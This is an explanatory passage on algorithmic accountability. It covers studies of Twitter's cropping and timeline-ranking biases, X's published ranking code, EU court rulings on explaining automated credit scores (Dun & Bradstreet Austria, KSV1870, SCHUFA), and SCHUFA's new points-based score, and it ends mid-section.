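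The two studies disagreed more sharply about the "male gaze", the complaint that crops showed women's bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues took 100 photos of women and 100 of men, choosing tall pictures with more than one salient area. In each group, at most three crops missed the head. In those cases, the model gave its highest score to something like a badge or the number on a sports shirt. Twitter reported finding no evidence of objectification.

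Prabhu and colleagues instead collected 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, where company logos cover the background. Twitter's software produced a crop resembling the male gaze in 138 of them, or 41%. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across albums. Twitter's model had often given its highest score to a logo beside the woman's body. Apple's model chose the face every time under the same cropping rule, and Google's software cut off part of a face in only three photos.

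Both studies therefore indicate that the crops occurred because text and logos received high scores. The rates differ because red-carpet photos are full of logos and the celebrity portraits mostly were not. Twitter correctly identified the cause of the crops it examined, but its result was poor evidence of how often users would see such crops. The critique suggests that the unusual attraction to logos may have come from the undisclosed training data or from shrinking the model to make it run faster, but outsiders could not check either possibility.

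### Paying people to find more faults

Yee thought her own paper was "pretty limited in scope", partly because it reduced race to Black and white. Rumman Chowdhury, who had since become head of the META team, proposed a bias bounty, modelled on the rewards that companies pay hackers for reporting security flaws. Executives, lawyers and the security team had to approve the plan. Twitter had already published the code, which helped because there were fewer trade secrets to protect.

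The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries. Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss university EPFL came first, using a counterfactual method to show that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Others found that the model rarely picked people with white hair, and that it preferred English text to Arabic script in memes. One entrant showed that adding a border around an image could prevent the crop.

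In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő applied Yee's method to photographs of homes around the world, labelled by family income. The model tended to pick poorer homes in photographs of walls and floors, but richer homes in photographs of soap, books and spices. From the scores, Verő suspected that it favoured clutter in rooms and shine and logos on objects. Her entry shows how one technical tendency can look like several social biases, depending on what is in the pictures.

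The entries added to the list of known faults within a week but did not establish what caused them. Twitter wrote afterwards that the biases were "often learned from the training data", which is plausible because the model learned what to score highly from records of where people looked. However, the winning entries Twitter described had tested the model's outputs, and Twitter's descriptions mention no comparison with the original eye-tracking records.

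AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant model, which people could already test by posting pictures. Opening the model that ranked the timeline would have been a much bigger step. Five winners shared $7,000 in prizes. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, welcomed the contest but told Tech Brew that awarding extra points for harms affecting more people discouraged work on small minorities.

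### Why Twitter stopped cropping

Yee and colleagues considered several ways to change the system:

| Option | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Choose a point at random, favouring high scores | The same photo could get a different crop each time |
| Crop around the average of the top points | The crop could land in the gap between two people |
| Offer the user a few of the top points | None of them may suit the photo |
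| Let the user mark the point | It adds a step for people who don't care about the crop |
| Show the whole photo | Very long or wide photos become tiny |

Twitter's researchers preferred to avoid cropping where possible. If a frame has room for only one of two people, even a perfectly fair model has to cut someone out, and it cannot account for what the picture means to the person posting it. Equal treatment on average would not help a user whose photo of two colleagues showed only one of them. A woman whose photo Twitter cropped to her chest would gain little from learning that the model had picked a logo.

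Twitter had reached a similar view before it had the new results. In its October 2020 statement, it promised to rely less on the model and give people more control. It began testing uncropped photos in March 2021 and released them to everyone on its phone apps that May, with a preview of how a tweet would look. Twitter concluded that cropping was "a decision best made by people". In September, Tech Brew reported that the company was still working to remove the model elsewhere, including on its website.

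Twitter could hand the cropping decision back to users because it didn't need a model to show photos, but a lender cannot let applicants decide on their own loans. Twitter's timeline was also a harder case, because somebody or something has to choose which of thousands of tweets to show first.

### Measuring political amplification

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) examined the timeline. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter, which gave them access to an experiment that outsiders could not have run. When the company introduced personalised timelines in 2016, it left out a random 1% of users, who continued to see tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers compared this group with a sample of users who had personalised timelines.

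They measured amplification as follows:

amplification = (share of personalised group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached) − 1

A party's amplification is 100% if, for example, its tweets reach 10% of the chronological group and 20% of the personalised group. The study covered tweets by elected legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of them, the main right-wing party had significantly higher amplification than the main left-wing one. In Germany, the difference was not significant. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties with many legislators generally had less amplification than moderate parties.

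When the researchers measured each politician separately, they found no significant link between party membership and amplification. This result and the party-level pattern can both be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two members of a party each reach 10 people in the chronological group, with no overlap, and 20 people each in a personalised group of the same size. Each politician's amplification is 100%. If they both reach the same 20 people in the personalised group, the party's total audience is still 20, so its amplification is zero. If they reach 40 different people, the party's amplification is 100%. The study therefore does not show that the timeline gave a typical right-wing politician a bigger boost than a left-wing one.

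Results for US news were weaker. Right-leaning sources were amplified slightly more than left-leaning ones, but the details depended on which organisation rated the sources' bias.

Since Twitter assigned users at random, the comparison is good evidence that personalisation changed what people saw. It is less reliable as an estimate of how much, because people in the chronological group still saw tweets that others had found through personalised timelines. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make their figures too low. Twitter had also used the same experiment to improve its ranking over the years.

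None of this identifies what in the ranking system produced the difference. The researchers mention that differences in how parties use Twitter might explain it, but they leave the mechanism to future work. The model could have been responding to how politicians wrote, how their followers behaved or something else, and each would need a different remedy.

### What happened to the team

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in early November the company laid off the META team along with thousands of other employees. TheWrap's *Twitter’s Human Rights Lawyer Says Elon Musk Axed the Entire Human Rights* quotes Joan Deitchman, a former engineering manager, as saying the whole team was gone. According to Fortune (2023), former employees said the team had been working on "important new research on political bias". The company lost the group best placed to follow up the question the 2021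 study had left open.

Outsiders have since measured amplification without access to Twitter's internal systems. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared users' personalised and chronological timelines and found that Musk's account received far more amplification than any other. The news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. The finding is consistent with a deliberate boost, but a model that had learned that people react to Musk might produce a similar result.

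*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used test accounts during the US presidential election and a measure based on Huszár and colleagues' work. Once a new account followed a few partisan accounts, its recommendations quickly filled with like-minded accounts. The researchers lacked access to Twitter's control group, so they compared partisan test accounts with politically balanced ones.

### What X has published about its ranking

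Twitter, which Musk renamed X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. He said the code would let outsiders work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that the release lacked key parameters, model weights and data.

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version of the code that X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code until they reached its source or something X had not published. Unpublished material stopped them at 13 points.

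One of them concerns the formula at the centre of the ranking. A model predicts how likely the user is to like a post, reply to it and so on, and the software combines the predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) determine which kinds of post score highly. A document that accompanied the 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, which would favour posts that start arguments as well as conversations. In the 2025 code, all 30 weights are set to 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero, and X loads the real values from elsewhere.

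The code reveals some deliberate choices. In 2023, it multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 that rule was no longer in use, but the checkmark was still an input to the ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer cannot tell whether the checkmark raises or lowers a post's score, because X has not released the model.

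X's language model, Grok, can also label posts as spam, violent or low quality, and the published code does not define these labels. Another label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for tracking and does not affect recommendations. The auditors found nothing in the release that contradicts this, but they could not check X's unpublished systems or see which parts of the code were switched on.

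In January 2026, X published a separate, rewritten version. PPC Land (2026) reported that Musk had promised to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. In its description of the code from May, X (2026) states that it has removed every hand-written feature and most fixed rules. A model based on Grok now learns what to show each user next from their past likes, replies and shares.

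This makes the published code less informative about causes, because a preference that the model has learned is spread across its internal numbers, not written in a line of code as the old boost for paying users was. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that such a model can favour right-wing populists without anyone programming it to, because angry posts attract reactions. That could explain the 2021 findings, but it is his expert opinion and he does not test it. The institute also noted that the January release lacked the training data, the final model and apparently the weights.

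The May release added a small trained model, so outsiders can now run the ranking process from start to finish and see how the steps fit together. However, the small model may rank posts quite differently from the one X uses.

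## Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria: ordered to explain a credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator considered her a poor credit risk because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a firm that sells credit ratings. She asked how D&B had reached its result. The case eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025 that people in her position have a right to an explanation.

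### From a refused contract to an unenforced judgment

The customer, whom the court papers call CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court. It argued that, because of a trade secret, it did not have to give CK any more information than it had already sent. D&B had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

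The Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B in October 2019. The company had two weeks to explain the logic or give adequate reasons for not doing so, but it sent nothing more. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it thought D&B had already told her enough.

CK challenged that refusal in Vienna's administrative court. In its request for a CJEU ruling, the court criticised the city for reconsidering a binding judgment instead of enforcing it (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). But the court could impose a daily penalty on D&B only after stating exactly what the company had to do, and a non-expert could not tell that from the 2019 judgment.

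### A good rating and a refusal

D&B's information indicated that CK's credit standing was very good, yet the operator had used D&B's assessment to refuse her a €10 contract. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien thought it highly likely that the information was untrue.

D&B may have calculated two results, one for the operator and another, using equal weights, for CK. The operator might instead have required an unusually high score, although that would be odd for such a small monthly payment. In either case, explaining why CK's rating was good could not show why the operator had rejected her.

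The Vienna court therefore asked whether the law entitled CK to check the explanation as well as receive it. If not, a company could satisfy a request with false information and the customer would have no way of knowing.

### What the court's expert wanted D&B to disclose

To work out what D&B should do, the Vienna court appointed a university professor as an expert. He listed four things CK needed at a minimum: the personal data D&B had used, the formula, the value D&B had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

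An invented example shows why "equal weighting" is not enough. Suppose a credit firm gives each customer separate values from 0 to 100 for age, address and sex, and averages them to get the score. An operator accepts customers who score at least 55.

| Factor | Customer's value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | One third |
| Address | 20 | One third |
| Sex | 60 | One third |

The customer scores 50 and the operator refuses her. The firm could truthfully tell her only that it weighted the factors equally, but she would not learn that her address had lowered her score. She could see that from the formula and her three values. The expert also wanted D&B to show, for each factor, the neighbouring range and its value. With that list, she could construct her own counterfactual explanation. If the next range of addresses is worth 40, living there would have raised her score to about 57, enough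 for a contract.

He also proposed a way to test whether D&B's account was faithful. A company can easily invent a formula that produces one customer's score, but it is much harder to invent one that also produces many other people's scores. D&B would therefore have to list at least 100 people scored with the same method, starting with those scored in the six months before and after CK's assessment. It would have to document how it had calculated each score, or at least 25 chosen by the court, and explain any score that the formula did not produce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to D&B's systems.

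This is a stronger check than those in the US study of refused credit card applicants, where the researchers could test only indirectly whether the stated reasons were right. It is also far more intrusive, because it involves other people's data and possibly a trade secret.

### What the regulation requires

Both articles at issue are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest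 the decision.

Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a company whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the decisions' significance and expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information without being asked.

None of these provisions expressly mentions a right to an explanation. That phrase comes from a recital in the regulation's introductory text, so companies had some room to argue that a general description of the system was enough. The CJEU rejected that view, reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the decision-making works and its result. In machine-learning terms, the person gets part of a global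 explanation and also a local one.

The judges also compared translations of the regulation. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information, the Romanian relevant information and the Spanish significant information. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The ruling includes both ideas, so a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access.

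A complex formula does not meet this standard on its own, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow them. A model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it, so a firm with a black-box model cannot defend itself by saying that its own data scientists do not know why the model produced a score.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the ruling does not use that term.

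The judges did not decide why CK was refused despite her good rating. If D&B had made a separate profile for the operator, CK was entitled to see it, and D&B would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result based on equal weighting.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a country cannot settle in advance a conflict that must be judged case by case. The GDPR does protect trade secrets, but they cannot justify refusing a person all information.

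A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must now show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the 100 comparison cases that the Vienna expert wanted. D&B could still persuade a court to keep its formula from CK.

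This arrangement also partly addresses the problem of false explanations. A court that has the formula can check whether the explanation given to the customer matches it, even if she never sees the formula. But someone at the court or authority must have the time and skill to check. In CK's case, the Vienna court needed a professor just to define what D&B should provide.

### Three explanations of one refusal

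How would a typical explanation fare under this standard? Suppose the loan applicant from the earlier examples lives in the EU. The bank's model predicted a 30% risk of default, above the bank's limit of 20%, after three missed payments. The bank could send any of three explanations:

| Method | What the applicant would read |
|---|---|
| List of inputs | We considered your income and your missed payments. Each can have a positive, negative or neutral effect. |
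| Counterfactual explanation | With one missed payment instead of three, your risk would have been 18% and we would have granted the loan. |
| Shapley values | Your missed payments added 14 percentage points to your predicted risk, and your income added 6. |

The list would almost certainly fail because it identifies the data, which the ruling requires, but not how the bank used them. KSV1870, an Austrian credit bureau, sent a customer something very similar. In *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde, Austria's data protection authority, found that telling him an input could have a positive, negative or neutral effect explained nothing, since no other effect is conceivable. KSV1870 had also told him that unpaid bills counted against people and that property counted in their favour, which the authority said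 was obvious to anyone.

The counterfactual is much more likely to comply, since it tells the applicant how different data would have changed the result. But the judges said only that a court could find such information sufficient, and one counterfactual can omit a lot. If the model also used the applicant's postcode, this letter would not mention it, although the ruling entitles people to understand which of their data a company used. A safer letter would include both the list and the counterfactual, and briefly describe how the model uses the data to estimate risk.

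It is harder to say whether Shapley values would satisfy the ruling, because it does not mention them. They show how much each input contributed to an individual decision. The Datenschutzbehörde ordered KSV1870 to make clear how important each input was and how it affected the result, and Shapley values could supply much of that. But they do not show the applicant what would have changed the decision.

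The words "actually applied" raise another difficulty. Shapley values are the company's calculation about its model, and some versions give credit to inputs that the model never used, so a letter based on one of those versions could misstate which data counted. The authority also wanted an explanation that an average person could follow, and the survey by Kaur and colleagues suggests that such numbers confuse even people with machine-learning experience.

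The two Shapley figures alone would therefore probably not be enough. They might be enough if the company treated missing inputs as independent, so that unused inputs got no credit, and added a plain description of the model and a counterfactual. No court has yet said so in this case.

Lawyers have also read the ruling differently. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) concludes that companies must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* instead emphasises that a complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed list of steps would not comply. A company that followed only the first reading might send customers pages of mathematics they could not use.

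The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The judges objected to the "mere communication" of a complex formula, so a company may include the formula if it also explains it. A formula as simple as the average of three values might itself be an intelligible explanation. Hirsch (2025) stays closer to the ruling and describes the duty as explaining the procedure and principles applied in the particular case.

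Two weeks after the ruling, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) sent its interpretation to the credit bureaus' trade body. It expected a high standard of explanation. Each explanation had to address the individual's case, and a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough. The authority warned that it could fine companies that didn't comply.

### When the company that refuses does not hold the model

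CK's operator had refused her, but D&B had made the assessment. The operator could have told her what rating it required, but perhaps not how D&B had calculated hers. D&B knew the calculation, but could say that it hadn't refused her. A customer could therefore be unable to get an explanation from either company. The CJEU had partly addressed this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, when it ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily.

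In the complaint against KSV1870, two companies each pointed to the other. In October 2023, a man applied through an agent for electricity and gas from the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute he received a welcome email and then a rejection because of his credit rating. The rejection referred him to KSV1870 for questions. He said that KSV1870 had given him a score of 403 on its RiskIndicator, where a higher number is worse. A later letter from Unsere Wasserkraft suggested that the company automatically rejected anyone with a score of 400 or more.

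KSV1870 told the authority that it only provided information, that the energy supplier made the decision, and that its calculation was a trade secret. The supplier argued that the rejection did not fall under Article 22 because the man had found energy elsewhere. It referred him to KSV1870's list of inputs for an explanation of the logic. When the authority asked KSV1870 whether the ruling in CK's case changed its position, it replied that the circumstances were different and that it had already explained the logic adequately.

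The Datenschutzbehörde decided in September 2025 that the supplier and KSV1870 had both made automated decisions and that both owed the man an explanation. It accepted that automation was necessary for the supplier to conclude contracts, because the supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. Checking even 6,000 by hand, at half an hour each, would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees. But KSV1870 had neither a contract with the man nor his consent, so the authority found its scoring unlawful and banned it from scoring him for automated decisions unless he agreed.

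Each company had four weeks to tell him which data went into the score, the mathematical and statistical principles behind it, how each input affected it and what the score could mean for a contract. The supplier could easily tell him that a score of 399 would have been enough, but that is useful only if he knows what would have lowered his score by four points. The supplier doesn't hold the model, so it would need information from KSV1870 to explain that, and the decision doesn't set out how to obtain it. A company that buys scores would be wise to secure that help in its contract with the bureau.

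Contesting the score helped the man, even without a proper explanation. KSV1870 checked the score by hand and gave him a better one. In January 2024, the electricity supplier offered him another tariff, but he had already signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

Either company could appeal within four weeks, and an appeal would normally suspend the order. The privacy group noyb, which represented the man, presented the decision as a win. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, cites the decision and a 2025 decision by Hamburg's authority as signs that regulators are now enforcing the CJEU's rulings.

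### What happened after the ruling

The CJEU ruled more than five years after the judgment in CK's favour. It interprets EU law and leaves national courts to apply it, so her case then went back to Vienna. No later decision by the Vienna court seems to have been published, so it is unclear what D&B finally had to send her, or whether anyone found out why a customer with a very good rating could not get a €10 contract.

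Other courts have since applied the ruling. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. The court found that calculating a score counts as an automated decision when other companies rely substantially on the score for their contracts, and that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h).

But people need more than a low score to use this right. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The data protection authority had ordered the credit bureau to explain its logic. A lower court dismissed the bureau's appeal, partly because the mail-order company could automatically stop customers with bad scores from paying by invoice or instalments. The higher court overturned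 that judgment because the lower court had found only that such a decision was possible, without establishing that the company had made one about him.

This makes the right hard to use for someone who never learns why a shop offered only advance payment. The customer may need the explanation to find out that a score was decisive, but can't get it without first establishing that there was a decision. CK did not have this problem, because the operator had told her that her credit rating was the reason.

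Germany has a similar dispute. In OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the court found no basis for stopping automated scoring when the claimant had not shown that a decision relied heavily on the score. *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (Schonhofen and Willecke, 2026) describes German courts disagreeing over where ordinary profiling ends and an automated decision begins. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, a December 2025 note by Kellner and Legath, covers another request for a CJEU ruling on automated credit scoring.

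Another Austrian judgment limits what people can get by asking for a copy of their data instead. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court decided that a general statistical value, such as the average default rate in a district, does not become someone's personal data just because a bureau used it in their score. The court left open whether the bureau would have to disclose such values under Article 15(1)(h). Someone who cannot point to a particular decision may therefore be unable to get them by either route.

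### The separate right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a company uses certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help a loan applicant even if a bank employee approved the model's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

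Article 86 places the duty to explain on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the AI system. In a case like CK's, the parties could dispute whether the deployer is the credit firm that runs the model or the operator that buys the score, so the new right may not settle who must explain a decision when one company produces the score and another acts on it.

The starting date of the right under Article 86 is also less clear now. It was originally 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the right arguably already applies. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and a company could reply that the rules for classifying systems have been postponed too. A refused applicant who wants an explanation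 before December 2027 has a stronger case under the GDPR.

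## SCHUFA: replacing an opaque score with one people can calculate

Germany's best-known credit bureau, SCHUFA, kept the formula for its credit scores secret for years. In March 2026 it introduced a new score that people can calculate themselves by adding up twelve numbers.

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) puts the number of companies that can look people up at about 11,000. They include banks, shops, phone operators and energy suppliers, and they report their customers' accounts, loans and unpaid bills to SCHUFA. Companies check a person's score before they lend money, sign a phone contract or send goods on invoice, and many landlords want to see a SCHUFA report too. Someone with a low score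 may have to pay more interest or pay in advance, or may be refused a contract.

### The old scores

Under the old system, SCHUFA calculated separate scores for each person for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecoms firms, shops and mail-order companies, drawing on about 250 data points. It compared each person with groups of people who had similar records in the past, and estimated, as a percentage, how likely the person was to pay.

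SCHUFA names logistic regression and gradient tree boosting as its credit scoring methods. Gradient tree boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. Such a model can predict well, but nobody can follow hundreds of trees by hand. The old system may therefore have been a black box in both of Rudin's senses, too complex to follow as well as secret. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA did not have to disclose its formula to the people it scored.

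SCHUFA showed its procedures to the data protection authority, and it says independent experts confirmed their quality. That may have reassured officials, but customers who were refused still didn't know why. They might not even have seen the score the company used, because SCHUFA says the new score is the first that both individuals and companies see. CK had the same problem in Austria, where her good rating did not explain why the phone operator refused her.

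In 2022, SCHUFA put a simulator online to give people an idea of how it scored them. According to Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022), the tool explained the scoring only superficially.

### When a score counts as a decision

The legal pressure came from a person called OQ in the court papers. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA provided a score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection commissioner saw no reason to act, so OQ sued the state. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU had to decide whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision about OQ.

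SCHUFA argued that it had not made an automated decision, because the companies that buy its scores make their own decisions. The judges noted that, in practice, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. They held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and another company "draws strongly" on that score to make, carry out or end a contract.

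Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that, under SCHUFA's argument, the bureau would not have had to tell customers the logic behind a score, and the bank would generally have had no such information to give. The ruling closes this gap by placing the duty on the company that holds the model. The court's 2025 ruling in CK's case then specified what an explanation must contain.

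SCHUFA began moving toward the new score before the 2023 ruling. BIIA reports that its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began opening up its procedures soon after she took office in 2020. The simulator appeared more than a year before the ruling. SCHUFA says it changed the score because its previous scores dated from 2016, people now take out more small loans and use more comparison websites, and they want control over their data. The ruling probably made it harder for SCHUFA to offer only a simulator.

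### Adding up a score

The new score started on 17 March 2026. It adds up points for twelve criteria, and the total runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA's website gives the points for each criterion, and Jäger lists the range for all twelve.

Maja, an invented customer, has had a current account with an overdraft for ten years and a credit card for six. She moved house eight months ago and has since applied for one new current account. Two online shops have checked her credit this year, a few months apart. She has no loans and has never left a bill unpaid.

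| Criterion | Possible points | Maja's record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 10 years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 6 years | 59 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 8 months | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Applications for accounts and cards, or new ones opened, in the past year | 0–117 | One | 82 |
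| Credit checks by other businesses in the past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest time left on an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Property loan or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **741** |

According to Expatica's *Credit score in Germany*, a score of 776 or more is "outstanding", 709 to 775 is "good", 642 to 708 is "acceptable" and anything lower is "sufficient". Maja's 741 is therefore "good". Without the application for a new account, she would have had 117 points on that line instead of 82, and her total would have been 776, just enough for "outstanding". She can recover those 35 points by making no further applications until this one is a year old.

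The same table shows how one forgotten bill could affect Maja's score. Under SCHUFA's *Payment disruption criteria*, a company can report an undisputed debt after two written reminders, provided it has warned the customer and at least four weeks have passed since the first reminder. While the debt is unpaid, Maja has no score, and companies that ask about her learn only that she has a payment default. Once she pays, she gets 100 points for that criterion instead of 264, which would leave her at 577 if nothing else changed. Her score would rise to 612 after a year and 629 after two. SCHUFA normally deletes the default three years after payment, and her score returns to 741. It can delete the default after 18 months if it is her only one and she paid within 100 days, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*.

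Maja needs no Shapley values for any of this. The formula is just

score = p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + … + p₁₂(x₁₂)

where x₁ is her record on the first criterion and p₁(x₁) is the number of points SCHUFA gives for it. This is a generalized additive model like the one that Kaur and colleagues tested, with steps in place of curves. Unlike the inputs in the earlier loan example, each criterion adds the same number of points in any order, so there is nothing to average. To compare Maja with another customer, she can subtract one column of points from the other.

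She has to remember, though, that one event can change several rows. Suppose a friend of hers has an old bank account, no credit card and no recent applications. People without a card get 24 points for that criterion, and people with a new card get none for the first six months. The application takes off another 35 points, so the friend's first card lowers the score by 59. After a year the application no longer counts and the card gets 23 points, so the friend's score is one point lower than it was without a card.

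The simplicity also rules out judgements that a person might think reasonable. If a third shop checks Maja's credit, she loses 31 points, and a customer with twenty years of perfect records would lose the same number.

### Rudin's argument and the missing accuracy figures

SCHUFA has done roughly what Rudin recommends. If it had kept its complex model and used SHAP to list reasons for each customer's score, somebody would have had to show that those reasons were faithful to the model. The new score doesn't need that check, because Maja does the same addition as SCHUFA.

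Besides citing the New York electrical grid, Rudin supports such models by arguing that for many problems, a large number of different models predict about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. The simple models she has in mind include points systems. Finding good whole-number points can be computationally hard, but people can use the resulting system without a computer.

The objection is that cutting about 250 data points to twelve criteria discards information, some of which may have helped to tell reliable customers from unreliable ones. If so, lenders who use the new score will either refuse more people who would have paid or lend to more people who won't, and other borrowers may end up covering the losses. In the study by Blattner and colleagues, the collection of decision trees predicted default somewhat better than the logistic regression, but that result concerns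 American credit cards and doesn't show whether the same is true in Germany.

Comparing how well SCHUFA's old and new scores predict default would require both scores for the same people and a record of who later defaulted. SCHUFA does not seem to have published such a comparison, or any figure for how well the new score predicts default. It says outside experts confirmed the quality of its methods, but that statement refers to logistic regression and tree boosting and gives no numbers. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch to the new score, so supervisors may have evidence that the public lacks.

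Rudin has suggested that any organisation introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. SCHUFA could make that comparison more easily than most, since it is running its old and new scores side by side. If the two were about equally accurate, that would strongly support her view that interpretable models can match black boxes, because SCHUFA has data on most of Germany's population. A large gap would show how much accuracy Germans give up for a score they can check.

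Customers have also lost an estimate of how likely they are to pay, which the old percentages gave them. SCHUFA dropped the percentages for clarity, and the new points don't represent a probability. PwC Legal warns that an old score of 98.5% does not become 985 points. Although Maja knows exactly how she got her 741 points, she doesn't know how many people with that score fail to pay their bills.

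### What customers complained about

More than 900,000 people registered with SCHUFA or its partner app, bonify, in the first five weeks. Some soon asked consumer advice centres for help. The vzbv review covers cases from March to May 2026 that advisers recorded because they were particularly striking. vzbv states that these cases do not show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population.

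Many of the complaints were about a sudden drop in score. One customer said the old system had moved him up and the new one had moved him sharply down a day later. Another had a score of 695, which is only "acceptable", despite having more than €300,000 in available money and no debts. SCHUFA responds to complaints about sudden drops by saying that the old and new scores are not comparable. This is correct, but explaining the drops would require comparing the two formulas, and SCHUFA has published only the new one.

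The second man's result is easier to understand. His €300,000 earned him no points because none of the twelve criteria covers savings or income. He could use the published table to see where he lost 304 points. The score may not be a fair measure of his ability to pay, since it leaves out his money, but a bank may ask about income separately before it lends.

Other people had asked SCHUFA specific questions and received only general information about the procedure. One man disagreed with his rating and asked for a review. By his account, SCHUFA replied that the score was correct and that the company could not change it. A customer in Saxony wanted to know which factors had changed his rating and how he could improve it. He could now use the published points to work out quite well how to improve his rating, but he would need the old formula to find out what had changed it.

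A published formula also helps people catch mistakes in their data, but this is only useful if the bureau corrects them. One customer noticed that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his move. Since time at an address is worth up to 94 points, the error could have been serious. SCHUFA offered to correct it if he sent an official registration certificate, which he would have had to pay for, and he says it never told him where the wrong date had come from. Another customer asked for information and a correction in early April and had heard nothing by the beginning of May.

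### Why a criterion counts

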